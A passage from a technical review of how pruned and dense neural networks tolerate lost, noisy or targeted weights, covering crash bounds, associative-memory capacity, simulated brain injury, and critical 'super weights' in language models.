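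Magnitude pruning may therefore remove less redundancy than one would expect from the number of deleted weights. For example, if a unit has 100 contributions of 0.9 and 900 of about 0.011, for a total of 100, its effective number of connections is 123. Removing the 900 small contributions lowers this to 100 and raises the relative spread only from 3.0% to 3.3%. If all 1,000 contributions had been equal, removing 900 would have raised the spread from 1% to 3.3%.

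### Guarantees against crashed units

Testing every combination of failures is impractical even for tiny networks. In *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017) tried every way of crashing up to five of the 48 units in a network that reads digits, using 60,000 images. The tests took about two months. A mathematical bound can give a guarantee without them.

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, derived one for the worst case. Consider a layer of units with outputs between 0 and 1 that all feed a single final output. The intact network's error is at most ε′, and the application allows an error of ε. Each crash changes the final output by at most the largest outgoing weight, w_max, so the network tolerates any combination of up to

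(ε − ε′) / w_max

crashes. If the network's error is at most 0.04, the limit is 0.10 and the largest weight is 0.01, any six units can crash. Halving the largest weight raises this to twelve, but the network then needs more units to produce the same output.

This formula doesn't contain the number of units, so pruning units with small outgoing weights leaves the guarantee unchanged unless it makes the network less accurate or retraining enlarges the largest weight. The guarantee covers only crashes. One faulty unit could ruin any network if it could send an arbitrarily large value.

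For random crashes, El Mhamdi and colleagues replaced the largest weight with the average absolute weight. The result is the number of crashes that keeps the expected error within the limit. If the absolute weights add up to W, their average is W/n, and the tolerable fraction of crashed units is

(ε − ε′) / W.

Spreading the same total over more units therefore lets the network tolerate more crashes, but not a larger fraction of crashed units. This agrees with the single-unit calculation, where the average loss didn't depend on n. Both bounds are stronger when the weights are small, and the worst-case bound is also stronger when they are evenly spread, because a single large weight weakens it.

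### How errors travel through layers

In the worst case, each later layer multiplies an error by up to

K × k × w_max,

where K is the steepest slope of the function that each unit applies to its sum, and k is the number of connections into a unit. With K = 1, 100 connections and a largest weight of 0.02, the error can double in each layer and grow 32-fold after five. Ten connections with weights of up to 0.2 give the same limit. Pruning improves this bound only if the surviving weights don't grow enough to make up for the missing ones.

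Damage usually affects several layers, so each one both passes on earlier errors and adds its own. If a layer multiplies the average squared error by λ² and adds ν, the total after L layers is

ν(1 + λ² + λ⁴ + … + λ^(2(L−1))).

For ten layers, this is about 2ν if λ² is 0.5, 10ν if λ² is 1, and 1,023ν if λ² is 2. Whether layers damp or amplify errors can matter more than a tenfold difference in the number of connections.

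El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault saw both patterns in small random networks. Crashing a unit further from the output did less harm when K was below 1 and more harm when K was above 1. The type of unit also mattered. A sigmoid squeezes every sum into the range from 0 to 1, which limits the damage from a very large error, while the common function that replaces negative sums with zero passes on positive errors in full. Choosing a low K to damp errors also weakens the useful signal and can make training slow or impossible.

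One narrow layer can leave a network vulnerable to damage even if the other layers are redundant. El-Mhamdi and colleagues found that, for small crash probabilities and layers in which neighbouring units do similar work, each layer adds a variance roughly proportional to 1 divided by its number of units. If two equally sensitive layers share 200 units, an even split gives 1/100 + 1/100 = 0.02, while a split of 190 and 10 gives 0.105, about five times as much. The pruned Llama-2 model with one nearly empty matrix might have a similar weakness. But the formula is based on units rather than weights, and such models can carry signals around a weak layer, so only a test can show whether it does.

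### Spare capacity and useful redundancy

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui point out that if some units could crash without harm, the designer could have left them out. So a network with the minimum number of units for its task can't tolerate any crash. But a network with many extra units doesn't necessarily tolerate crashes, because it may still depend on a few of its units.

Suppose a unit has 100 useful connections with weights of 1 and 900 idle ones with weights of 0. The table shows the effect of pruning the idle connections so that the device no longer stores them.

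| | Idle connections kept | Idle connections removed |
|---|---|---|
| Relative spread after deleting each connection with 10% probability | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Average loss after exactly ten random deletions | 1% | 10% |
| Standard deviation with added errors (σ = 0.1) | 3.2 | 1.0 |

When a fixed fraction of connections is deleted, the idle ones give no protection. They help only if the number of faults is fixed, because nine out of ten faults then hit idle connections. Added errors can activate idle connections and disturb the output, so removing those connections is a clear improvement.

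In *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing*, Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve (2015) review a long-running disagreement about how much of a network's spare capacity turns into redundancy. Some earlier researchers expected fault tolerance to grow automatically with the number of units. Von Seelen and Mallot argued instead that networks use all their resources to balance accuracy against computing time, so reserve capacity isn't the same as redundancy. Carter and Segee found that pruning often didn't make networks much less fault-tolerant, which makes sense if the removed parts contributed little.

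Ordinary training has little reason to spread the work. If ten inputs are always equal, one weight of 10 and ten weights of 1 give exactly the same output and the same error. Random deletions during training change this. If the correct output is T, the expected squared error becomes

(T − (1 − p)S)² + p(1 − p)Σcᵢ².

The last term is ten times larger for one contribution of 10 than for ten contributions of 1, so training now favours the even arrangement. A penalty on the squares of the weights has a similar effect, while a penalty on their absolute values is the same for both arrangements.

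Experiments support the idea that training affects how well a network withstands damage. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault found smaller errors after crashes in digit-recognition networks trained with dropout, which randomly silences units. In a 1992 dissertation, Segee reported that random intermittent faults during training made one type of network so tolerant that losing any single weight had no effect or even improved its performance.

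With ordinary training, extra size can still help, but inefficiently. *A Study of Deep Learning Robustness Against Computation Failures* (2017) reports how many weights such networks need to reach a target error despite faults. The number rose more slowly when faults erased values than when they replaced them with wrong ones. The networks also used the extra weights less efficiently when the target error was lower.

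### Memories in a network that loses its links

Mathematicians can calculate how much redundancy remains in associative memories, which are pattern-storing networks like the one Chechik and colleagues studied. *The Devil and the Network* (Biswas and Venkatesh, 1990) used these networks to examine two "folk theorems": that damage to a neural network's components doesn't greatly affect its computation, and that a network needs dense connections to use its resources efficiently.

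Their network has n units with states of +1 or −1. The weights follow Hebb's rule as before, with an average activity of zero. To recall a memory, the network starts from a copy in which each state is reversed with probability ρ. All the units then update at once, each taking the sign of the sum of its weighted inputs. Biswas and Venkatesh require this single step to correct every error, with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows. The capacity is the threshold number of random memories. With fewer, this step almost certainly works for all of them, and with more, it almost certainly doesn't.

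An imaginary devil then cuts links at random and keeps each one with probability c. The capacity becomes

(1 − 2ρ)² cn / (2 log(cn²)),

where log is the natural logarithm. The table applies this to 10,000 units and ρ = 10%, though the theorem is exact only in the limit of very large networks.

| Links kept | Capacity (memories) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 174 |
| 50% | 90 |
| 10% | 20 |
| 1% | 2 |

The capacity falls roughly in proportion to the number of links and collapses only when each unit has about log n links left, which is around nine in this example. This supports the first folk theorem, but a network's redundancy depends on how much of its capacity is in use. A network that holds 15 memories could lose 90% of its links and still recall them all, while one that holds 170 could lose almost none. If pruning leaves a network only just able to do its task, further losses will do harm immediately.

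Bhattacharjee and Martin (2025), in *Accuracy and capacity of Modern Hopfield networks with synaptic noise*, extended this to networks whose links can join more than two units. Randomly deleting links again reduces capacity in proportion, so losing 10% of the links leaves 90% of the capacity. Reversing the signs of 10% of the links leaves only 64%, because a reversed link works against the correct answer. Adding random noise with variance v to every weight has the same effect as storing v extra memories. If v were 10, a dense network with room for 174 memories would drop to about 164, while a sparse one with room for 20 would drop to about 10. Sparsity gives no protection against added error here, because the surviving weights don't grow to restore the signal.

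The second folk theorem holds up less well. Biswas and Venkatesh also divided the units into separate blocks of b units, with every link inside a block and none between blocks. If the memories can be any patterns, the capacity is

(1 − 2ρ)² b / (2 log(bn)).

Two blocks of 5,000 units could store 90 memories, about half as many as the fully connected network. Randomly cutting the full network to the same number of links would leave it with the same capacity.

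The result changes dramatically if the memories suit the wiring. Suppose that each block stores its own set of partial patterns, and that every combination of one pattern from each block counts as a memory. With n/b blocks, the capacity is then

[(1 − 2ρ)² b / (2 log(bn))]^(n/b).

Two blocks of 5,000 units give about 8,100 memories, and four blocks of 2,500 give nearly five million. Much of this increase comes from counting each combination of the blocks' patterns as a separate memory. The two-block network stores 90 patterns in each half, or about 0.9 million bits, while the fully connected network stores 174 patterns of 10,000 bits, or 1.7 million. The two-block network has half as many links, so both networks store about 0.018 bits per link.

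Sparse wiring has a clearer advantage when capacity is measured per connection. *Reducing a cortical network to a Potts model yields storage capacity estimates* (2017) gives limits for this kind of memory of about 0.14 patterns per connection into each unit when every unit connects to every other, and 0.64 when units have only a few random connections. As in Chechik and colleagues' analysis, dense wiring stores the largest number of arbitrary memories in a fixed number of units, but sparse wiring can make better use of each connection.

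## Random loss of connections: what experiments found

In theory, losing a fixed fraction of connections at random reduces a unit's signal by the same average share in sparse and dense networks, but the loss varies more in sparse ones. Trained networks depart from this theory because their weights are unequal and each layer passes its errors on to the next. In one of the most detailed experiments on random loss, reported in *Modeling cognitive deficits following neurodegenerative diseases and traumatic brain injuries*, Lusch, Weholt and colleagues (2016) damaged image classifiers to imitate head injuries and conditions such as Alzheimer's disease.

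### Imitating brain injury

Head injuries and many brain diseases cause swellings in axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's signals to other neurons. The signals are short pulses, and a swelling can affect them in four ways. Lusch and colleagues translated each one into a change to a weight:

| Effect of the swelling | What happens to the pulses | Change to the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission | All of them pass | None |
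| Filtering | Pulses that come too close together get lost | Reduced by a formula (0.5 becomes about 0.37), plus random noise |
| Reflection | Half of them pass | Halved |
| Blockage | None of them pass | Set to zero |

Their first experiments used only blockage, which has the same effect as a stuck-at-zero fault. They zeroed a percentage of the weights, chosen at random across all layers, left the biases alone and measured accuracy without retraining. For each new test they went back to the intact network and chose a new random set of weights to zero.

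They used three networks. The first reads handwritten digits, the second sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and the third decides whether two photographs show the same person. In each case, accuracy fell along an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

accuracy = g + a / (1 + exp(k(x − m))),

where x is the fraction of weights damaged and g is the accuracy of guessing. The midpoint m is the damage at which accuracy is halfway between g and g + a, and k sets how steep the fall is. These are the values that Lusch and colleagues fitted:

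| Network | Weights | Accuracy before damage | g | a | k | Midpoint m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 83,000 | 98.7% | 10% | 0.94 | 7.9 | 38% |
| Objects | 61 million | 54.6% | 0.1% | 0.64 | 13 | 12% |
| Faces | 134 million | 81.6% | 50% | 0.31 | 30 | 58% |

Larger networks didn't always withstand more damage. The object classifier has over 700 times as many weights as the digit reader, but it reached its midpoint at less than a third of the damage. It also has a much harder task, with 1,000 possible answers instead of ten. The face network kept its original accuracy until more than half its weights were gone, though it only has to choose between two answers. All three networks were trained with dropout, which encourages redundancy, so networks trained without it might do worse.

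Results varied a lot between images, which the averages don't show. The object classifier first misread a picture of a single green pepper at 12% damage, and sometimes got it right again at higher levels. It misread a more cluttered picture of vegetables at only 4%. Some of its early mistakes were sensible, such as calling the green pepper a Granny Smith apple or a tennis ball, while later ones, such as "hair slide", were harder to understand. The damaged digit reader overused 0, 4 and 9 at 20% damage, and at 40% the overused answers included 1 and 6. With every weight at zero, it called every image a 1, because only the biases still affected its output.

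### How much depends on which weights are lost

Lusch and colleagues found that results varied widely in all three networks even when the amount of damage was the same, and traced this partly to the size of the weights that happened to be damaged. They suggest that something similar might explain why two soldiers near the same explosion can have very different symptoms. This is speculative, since the model leaves out most of what happens in an injured brain.

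They also removed the digit reader's weights in order of size to see how far the results could vary. Removing the largest first was roughly the worst case, and accuracy fell steeply from the start. Removing the smallest first was roughly the best case, with accuracy still at 91.47% after 69.4% of the weights had gone. The fitted curve for random removal gives about 17% at that point. Lusch and colleagues call these cases approximate because size doesn't fully determine how much a weight matters, as the two-weight example showed earlier.

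The best case, removing the smallest weights first, is the same as ordinary magnitude pruning. The researchers used it to make the digit reader more like a brain. Brains have to limit the energy their connections use, but the digit reader had far more weights than it needed, which made it "artificially resistant to damage". The researchers chose the point on the best-case curve where accuracy begins to fall quickly, and permanently removed the smallest 69.4% of the weights. This lowered accuracy from 98.74% to 91.47%.

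They don't report retraining the network after this cut. They probably didn't, since they suggest retraining a damaged network with its lost weights held at zero as future work, and describe this as difficult to set up. Lusch's dissertation, *Machine learning and data decompositions for complex networked dynamical systems* (2016), gives the same accuracies and doesn't mention retraining either. In the abstract of the journal version, Lusch, Weholt and colleagues (2018) still describe pruning the networks to make them "less over-engineered" and report that the harm depends greatly on which connections are lost.

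### Comparing the original and pruned digit readers

Lusch and colleagues also fitted a curve to the pruned network, with a = 0.98, k = 6.3 and a midpoint of 25%. They don't compare it directly with the original network, but their fitted values make this possible. Putting those values into the formula gives the second and third columns of the table below.

| Weights randomly set to zero | Original network | Pruned network | Original network after first losing 15% at random |
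|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.6% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| 10% | 94.7% | 80.6% | 81.8% |
| 20% | 85.7% | 66.7% | 68.5% |
| 30% | 71.4% | 51.3% | 52.9% |
| 40% | 53.3% | 37.4% | 38.1% |
| 50% | 36.3% | 26.8% | 26.8% |

With no damage, the fits give accuracies of 99.6% and 91.2%, slightly off the measured 98.7% and 91.5%. The gap between the networks is much larger than these errors. At 20% damage, the original network's accuracy is about 86% and the pruned one's is about 67%.

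Part of this gap existed before any damage, because the pruned network started about 8 points lower. But the pruned network also lost more relative to where it started. At 20% damage, it kept 70% of its accuracy above guessing, while the original kept 85%.

The surviving weights apparently kept their old values after pruning, so the two networks differ only in their small weights. A random loss of 20% removes about a fifth of the large weights from either network, but the original still has most of its small ones. These add about 8 points to the accuracy of an intact network, and 19 or 20 points when 20% to 30% of the weights are missing. The small weights were therefore partly a reserve that mattered more once some of the large ones were lost.

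The last column shows that this doesn't have to be a weakness specific to sparse networks. According to the fitted curve, the original network would fall to 91.2% accuracy after losing about 15% of its weights at random. If both networks then lost the same share of their remaining weights, anywhere from 10% to 50%, their accuracies would stay within 2 points of each other. By this measure, removing the smallest 69.4% of the weights reduced accuracy and tolerance of further loss about as much as removing 15% at random. The experiment can't show whether a pruned network that had recovered its full accuracy would also be easier to damage.

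Lusch and colleagues don't specify whether the pruned network's damage is a percentage of all 83,000 original weights or of the roughly 25,400 that survived pruning. If they chose weights uniformly at random, both methods remove the same number of surviving weights on average. Losing 20% of the survivors removes about 5,080 weights. Losing 20% of all the original positions affects 16,600, but about 11,520 of those already hold zeros, so this also removes about 5,080 surviving weights.

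The pruned network looks far more fragile if both networks suffer the same number of faults, all on surviving weights, than if both have the same fault rate per weight. In the first case, 8,300 faults would destroy 10% of the original network's weights but 33% of the pruned network's, and the fitted curves give accuracies of about 95% and 47%. At a fixed rate of 10% per weight, the pruned network would suffer only about 2,540 faults, and the accuracies would be about 95% and 81%.

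### Weakened connections

Lusch and colleagues used data from other researchers, who had injured the optic nerves of rats and measured the swellings over the next two days. Most of the injured axons still carried some signals. From these measurements, Lusch and colleagues took a mixture of 30% blockage, 45% reflection, 20% filtering and 5% transmission, and applied it to the pruned digit reader.

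The mixture did much less harm than blockage alone. At 40% damage, the fitted curves give an accuracy of about 71% for the mixture and 37% for blockage. The 71% may be a few points too high, because the curve for the mixture starts at 96% instead of the measured 91.5%. Blocked weights probably caused more than half of the mixture's loss of accuracy. When the mixture injures 40% of the weights, it blocks 12% of all weights, and blocking that 12% alone would reduce accuracy to about 78%. Filtering alone did the least harm, followed closely by reflection.

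In other trials, the damage built up over time, as it does in a degenerative disease. When 1% of the connections were injured at each step, average accuracy followed nearly the same curve as it did with sudden injuries of the same total size. Accuracy changed more smoothly within each trial, because every step added to the previous injuries instead of starting again with a new random set. When the rate of injury rose over time, accuracy fell slowly at first and quickly later. Unlike a brain with a slow disease, though, the simulated network couldn't learn between steps.

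A related study of an associative memory, *Estimating Memory Deterioration Rates Following Neurodegeneration and Traumatic Brain Injuries*, also found that mixed injuries gave significantly different results from all-or-nothing ones, which may limit how far such experiments can be generalised. *On simulating neural damage in connectionist networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020) reviews how researchers have damaged model brains, including by removing connections or units, scaling weights, and adding noise to weights or to units' activity. Some theories of brain disorders depend on these methods having different effects on behaviour, though researchers have often assumed that the effects are equivalent. A network's tolerance of lost connections may therefore be a poor guide to its tolerance of noisy ones.

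### Damage after pruning and retraining

Dangarikar and Merkel's 2026 experiment is closer to how engineers prune, because they retrained the pruned network and recovered its accuracy before damaging it. Their digit-recognition network has three convolutional layers, with 32, 64 and 64 filters, and a final layer of ten units. They removed the smallest 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the weights, ranked across all layers. All the networks in the next table had adversarial training, which made them less tolerant of lost weights than ordinary training did.

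Dangarikar and Merkel then set random surviving weights to zero. The table shows their results, averaged over five runs, when 40% of the surviving weights were lost. The last column is for images altered to cause mistakes.

| Pruned | Original weights left after faults | Accuracy before faults | Accuracy after faults | Standard deviation (points) | Accuracy after faults, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
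| 0% | 60% | 98.4% | 70.4% | 31.1 | 60.5% |
| 20% | 48% | 98.4% | 80.9% | 13.8 | 71.1% |
| 40% | 36% | 98.3% | 93.6% | 1.4 | 81.1% |
| 60% | 24% | 98.4% | 89.1% | 7.0 | 79.0% |
| 80% | 12% | 98.3% | 72.4% | 17.0 | 54.8% |

Moderate pruning seems to have made the network much tougher, since the version with 40% of its weights pruned scored 23 points more than the unpruned one. But a single bad run could have produced most of that difference. For example, four runs at 84% and one at 15% would give nearly the same average and standard deviation as the unpruned network's. With a standard deviation of 31 points, an average of five runs is uncertain by about

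31 / √5 ≈ 14 points,

so the 23-point advantage is less than twice the uncertainty. The altered images don't add independent support, because they test the same few networks.

The results don't show that heavy pruning is harmless either. The network with 80% of its weights pruned scored 2 points more than the unpruned one, but the uncertainty in that difference is about 16 points. Pruning could have had a large benefit or harm that five runs were too few to detect. At 80% faults, all the networks scored between 11% and 13%, too close to guessing to reveal any difference between them.

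Dangarikar and Merkel conclude that pruning didn't significantly increase sensitivity to faults, and advise reading their results as general trends. They retrained the pruned networks, so if the unpruned network didn't get the same extra training, some of the difference between them may come from that.

Measuring damage as a percentage of each network's remaining weights also helps the pruned networks. After 80% pruning, losing 40% of the remaining weights removes only 8% of the original number. The unpruned network would probably have stayed close to its full accuracy after losing that many, so a comparison with equal numbers of faults would have favoured it.

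Still, a network with only a fifth of its weights showed no obvious extra weakness, whereas the pruned network in Lusch and colleagues' experiment did, even with 31% of its weights left. Retraining is one likely reason for the different results, because it restored the accuracy lost to pruning. The networks, the training and the exact amounts of damage also differed, so comparing the two experiments can't show how much retraining helped.

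An older test zeroed a single weight instead of a fraction of the weights. Dangarikar and Merkel cite Segee and Carter's 1991 finding that pruning had no significant effect on a network's tolerance to this fault. The test should put pruning at a disadvantage, because one weight is a larger share of a pruned network. But losing one weight is also very mild damage, which a network may survive even with little redundancy.

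### Early layers are more fragile

All these tests spread the damage over the whole network, which can hide a weak layer. In *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017) damaged AlexNet one layer at a time, without pruning or retraining it. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses, and averaged three to five runs with different random damage.

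| Damaged layer | Number of weights | Share of them set to zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 79.1% |
| First convolutional | 35,000 | 50% | 26.9% |
| Second convolutional | 307,000 | 50% | 60.7% |
| Third, fourth or fifth convolutional | 442,000 to 885,000 | 50% | at least 70.8% |
| First or second fully connected | 17 or 38 million | 80% | at least 75.3% |

The first layer holds less than 0.1% of AlexNet's weights, but damaging it did the most harm. Removing 30% of its weights was worse than removing 70% from the third, fourth or fifth convolutional layer. Cheney and colleagues suggest that later layers receive many overlapping descriptions of the image, so they can use one if another is lost, while the first layer receives only the pixels. Errors in the first layer also pass through every later layer, but this can't be the whole explanation. If it were, damaging the fourth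 layer would do clearly more harm than damaging the fifth, but the differences among the last three convolutional layers were small.

The two large fully connected layers were trained with dropout, which probably explains much of their tolerance. They also have by far the most weights, so it isn't clear how much each factor helped.

Removing whole filters did more harm than removing the same share of individual weights. Removing 30% of the first layer's filters cut accuracy by more than 70% of its original value, and removing half cut it by more than 95%. In the other convolutional layers, accuracy fell roughly linearly as filters were removed, but it barely changed at first when the same number of weights was removed at random. A filter that has lost some weights can still produce a rough version of its usual output, while a missing filter produces none. A count of lost weights can therefore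 be misleading without information about how they were grouped.

The layers after the second also tolerated noise well. When Cheney and colleagues added random noise with the same standard deviation as the weights to every weight in one of these layers, accuracy fell by less than 6% of its original value. The pattern was broadly similar in VGG-16, where later layers were usually more robust than early ones, although the second layer held up unexpectedly well.

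Lusch and colleagues' object classifier looks surprisingly fragile next to these results. It has the same arrangement of five convolutional and three fully connected layers as AlexNet, but it lost about 40% of its accuracy when only 12% of its weights were removed. Cheney and colleagues found that accuracy fell about linearly as the first layer lost weights, so a 12% loss there would lower AlexNet's accuracy by roughly a sixth. Damage in the other seven layers adds to this, so tests on one layer at a time can make a network look much safer than it is when every layer is damaged. Lusch and colleagues also used a stricter test, since they accepted only the network's best guess.

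The two pruned versions of AlexNet described earlier differ most in this fragile layer, where Han and colleagues kept 84% of the weights and energy-aware pruning kept only 17%. The second version might therefore have far fewer spare weights there. An engineer could check this by damaging that layer on its own.

### Extra units that didn't help

Emmerson and Damper (1993), in *Determining and improving the fault tolerance of multilayer perceptrons*, found that extra hidden units, which sit between the input and the final layer, didn't improve fault tolerance and even seemed to be a liability. They trained small networks with different numbers of hidden units on a pattern-recognition task and then damaged them. They had expected the extra units to help, as they should if random loss hurts mainly because a network has little spare capacity.

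Every network with a hidden layer tolerated the loss of connections considerably better than the network without one, even though one of them had fewer adjustable weights. So in this comparison the arrangement of the weights mattered more than their number.

Emmerson and Damper also used a simple technique they called augmentation to turn the unused units into an advantage. The extra units could protect the network, but ordinary training hadn't made them do so, as the calculation in the previous section would suggest. Pruning excess units therefore doesn't necessarily remove any protection. However, Emmerson and Damper's networks were tiny by current standards, and small weights did provide a useful reserve in Lusch and colleagues' network, which was trained with dropout.

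### Language models

The experiments on language models described here all start with a dense model. They show how much loss of connections such a model can tolerate, but not whether pruning it first would make further random loss more harmful.

Very small random losses seem to do almost nothing. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes a search for the weights that language models need to produce harmful answers. Removing those weights made the models' answers much less harmful. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of weights at random from each part of the model, with about the same distribution of sizes. In three random draws, this barely changed the models' harmfulness or general abilities. Because the random weights were about as large as the targeted ones, size alone doesn't explain why removing the targeted weights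 had such a large effect.

Larger losses can cause damage that common measures miss. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi (2026) removed 30%, 50% or 70% of the ordinary units and attention heads in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Attention heads bring in information from earlier words. Faumi chose the components at random or by magnitude, then tested the model on sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to", where the right continuation is "Anna".

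After magnitude pruning of 30% of the units, the model chose the right name only 17.7% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing between the two names. All 26 attention heads known to handle this task remained, but the ones that normally favour the right name now favoured the wrong one. Yet the model's perplexity was 74.6, better than the 140.1 measured after random removal of attention heads. A single average score can therefore rank two damaged models in the wrong order for a particular task.

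The share of a language model that can be lost also depends on its size and task. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* tested four Qwen models that specialise in mathematics or programming, and compared selective, random and reverse pruning. These are the scores for selective pruning, in per cent, from *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026):

| Pruned | Mathematics, 7 billion weights | Mathematics, 1.5 billion | Programming, 7 billion | Programming, 1.5 billion |
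|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.5 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 62.8 |
| 10% | 92.2 | 82.1 | 79.3 | 45.1 |
| 20% | 85.7 | 68.9 | 65.9 | 32.9 |
| 35% | 57.9 | 22.4 | 43.3 | 6.7 |

The larger models kept more of their original scores in both subjects. The results also show that a model can tolerate much more pruning on one task than on another. At 10% pruning, the smaller programming model had lost over a quarter of its score, while the smaller mathematics model had hardly changed. Because the pruning was selective, these results don't estimate the effect of random faults.

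Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, looked for a general formula. They pruned ten models with between 1.3 and 30 billion weights, using three methods and removing 10% to 90%. They then fitted the curve

score after pruning = original score × P₀ × (1 − r)^α,

where r is the fraction removed, P₀ is a correction and α measures how quickly the score falls. The average α was 0.22 for reasoning questions and 2.42 for questions about a passage of text. Larger models such as OPT-30B usually stayed competitive up to 30% or 40% pruning, while small, efficient ones such as LLaMA-3.2-3B fell sharply before 20%.

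Part of the remarkable resilience that Sengupta and colleagues report in reasoning comes from how they scored it. Their reasoning tests are multiple-choice, and guessing would score about 35% on average. Llama-7B scored 64% before pruning, so it would keep over half its score even if it lost all ability to reason. With P₀ = 0.95, the formula predicts a score of about 37% at 90% pruning, nearly the same as guessing. Comparing accuracy above guessing, as in the digit-reader example, would make the decline look much steeper.

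The formula implies that a pruned model would be no more fragile than a dense one when both lose the same fraction of their remaining weights. If a model loses a fraction r₁ of its weights and then a fraction r₂ of what remains, the share left is (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂). Losing 10% of the remaining weights would therefore multiply the score by 0.9^α, whether or not the model had already been pruned. For α = 2.42, that is a loss of about 23%.

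That prediction depends on a smooth curve, but the measured curves often drop suddenly. For questions about a passage, the fitted P₀ was 1.45, so the formula gives 112% of the original score at 10% pruning. Sengupta and colleagues explain that the score stays almost level at first and then collapses, which the formula can't reproduce. A model already pruned close to such a drop would lose far more from the next 10% than a dense one.

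## Targeted damage: losing the connections that matter most

Random damage to a dense network mostly hits small weights that matter little. Magnitude pruning removes those weights, so later faults can only hit larger ones. Suppose that a network has 1,000 weights, that it can't afford to lose any of the 20 largest, and that pruning removes the smallest 800:

| | Dense network, 1,000 weights | Pruned network, 200 weights |
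|---|---|---|
| Chance that one random fault hits a critical weight | 2% | 10% |
| Critical weights lost on average if 1% of weights fail | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Weights lost in an attack on the largest 10% | 100 | 20 |

With a fixed failure rate per weight, the pruned network has fewer faults, which cancels out the greater danger of each one. An attack on the 20 largest weights destroys the same 20 in both networks, as long as nobody has retrained the pruned one. An attack on the largest 10% destroys five times as many weights in the dense network.

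Retraining can change which weights are critical, because the remaining weights take over the functions of the removed ones. The pruned network may then have more than 20 critical weights.

### Damaging networks with 99% sparsity

Sulyok and colleagues compared random and targeted loss of connections in networks that start with very few. Their networks take images of 28 by 28 pixels as input and have three layers of 1,000 units. Only 1% of the possible connections into these layers exist, about 28,000, so each unit has eight to ten inputs on average. A small dense layer then produces the answer. The images come from four sets, which show handwritten digits, clothing, Japanese characters and letters of the alphabet.

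Sulyok and colleagues used dynamic sparse training, replacing a small share of the weakest links after each pass through the training images. They placed the new links at random in some networks, as in SET, and in others used a rule called CH3L3, which predicts from the existing links where a missing one most likely belongs. The CH3L3 networks learned faster, but each round of replacement took about twice as long, and the final accuracies were nearly the same.

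Sulyok and colleagues then removed links without retraining and averaged the results over 32 networks:

| Order of removal | What happened to accuracy |
|---|---|
| Largest first | Fell almost vertically and reached its minimum after a few per cent of the links |
| Random | Fell steadily and reached its minimum at about 80% |
| Smallest first | Fell only slightly up to about 80%, then steeply |

The paper gives two ranges for the collapse under largest-first removal. Its results section puts the minimum at 1% to 5% of the links, and its discussion puts it at 3% to 10%. Even at 10%, random removal did the same harm only after eight times as many links were destroyed.

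The smallest-first result is surprising, because removing 80% of the links from a network with 99% sparsity leaves only 0.2% of the possible links. Even a very sparse network can have many links it hardly needs. The training method may have contributed to this, because each time it changes the links, it adds some with values near zero, and those added at the very end had no time to grow.

The rule for adding links made a modest difference. Networks with randomly placed links withstood smallest-first removal better on all four sets of images, while CH3L3 networks withstood random removal slightly better on three and about equally well on the fourth. Sulyok and colleagues attribute both results to weight size, since the networks with randomly placed links have more weights between about 0.2 and 1. This explanation makes sense for smallest-first removal, which leaves those networks with larger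 weights at every stage. It is less convincing for random removal, which takes the same share of large weights from both kinds of network.

The paper also contradicts itself about noise. According to the results section, CH3L3 networks withstood random noise in their weights slightly better on all four sets of images, but according to the discussion, the networks with random placement did. The possible conflict mentioned earlier, between tolerating deletion and tolerating noise, exists only if the discussion is right. If the results section is right, CH3L3 networks tolerated both deletion and noise slightly better on three sets of images, and there is no conflict.

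Sulyok and colleagues conclude that changing the connections during training "maintains robustness", but they didn't damage a dense network for comparison, so their results can't show whether sparsity helps or hurts. A steep fall in performance when the largest connections are removed first isn't specific to sparse networks, since Lusch and colleagues saw one in their unpruned digit reader too.

### Single weights that language models can't lose

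In language models, the most important weights aren't necessarily the largest. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set a single weight in Llama-7B to zero and compared the effect with that of zeroing 7,000 other large weights, some of them larger than the critical one:

| Weights set to zero | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
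| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| One critical weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |

Guessing would score about 29%. Without the critical weight, the model wrote gibberish and strongly favoured common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" an 81% probability of being the next word. The damaged model's most likely next word was "the", at 9%.

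The critical weight helps produce one very large number, which passes through all the later layers. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored this number, average accuracy recovered to about 50%, so the number accounts for only part of the weight's importance. Most of the models they examined had three or fewer such weights, and none had more than six.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the effect in five models. In the smallest, OLMo-1B, zeroing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to about 48,000 and lowered accuracy on four-choice science questions from 60.6% to 27.0%. The larger OLMo-7B had a similar rise in perplexity, but its accuracy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Multiple-choice tests can understate this kind of damage because a model that can no longer write sensible text may still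 pick the right answer from a short list.

In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the two largest weights of the type that had been critical elsewhere, and nothing measurable changed. They conclude that not all language models have critical weights, but their test doesn't establish this, because these five models may have critical weights that aren't the largest. The test does show that removing the largest weights first, which is close to the worst case for a small network that reads digits, can be far from the worst case for a language model.

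Mixture-of-experts models may have a similar weakness on a larger scale. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that the output depends heavily on a very small number of experts.

A single critical weight also affects random damage. If 10% of the weights fail at random, the critical one is among them in one trial out of ten. A model with six critical weights would lose at least one of them in

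1 − 0.9⁶ = 47%

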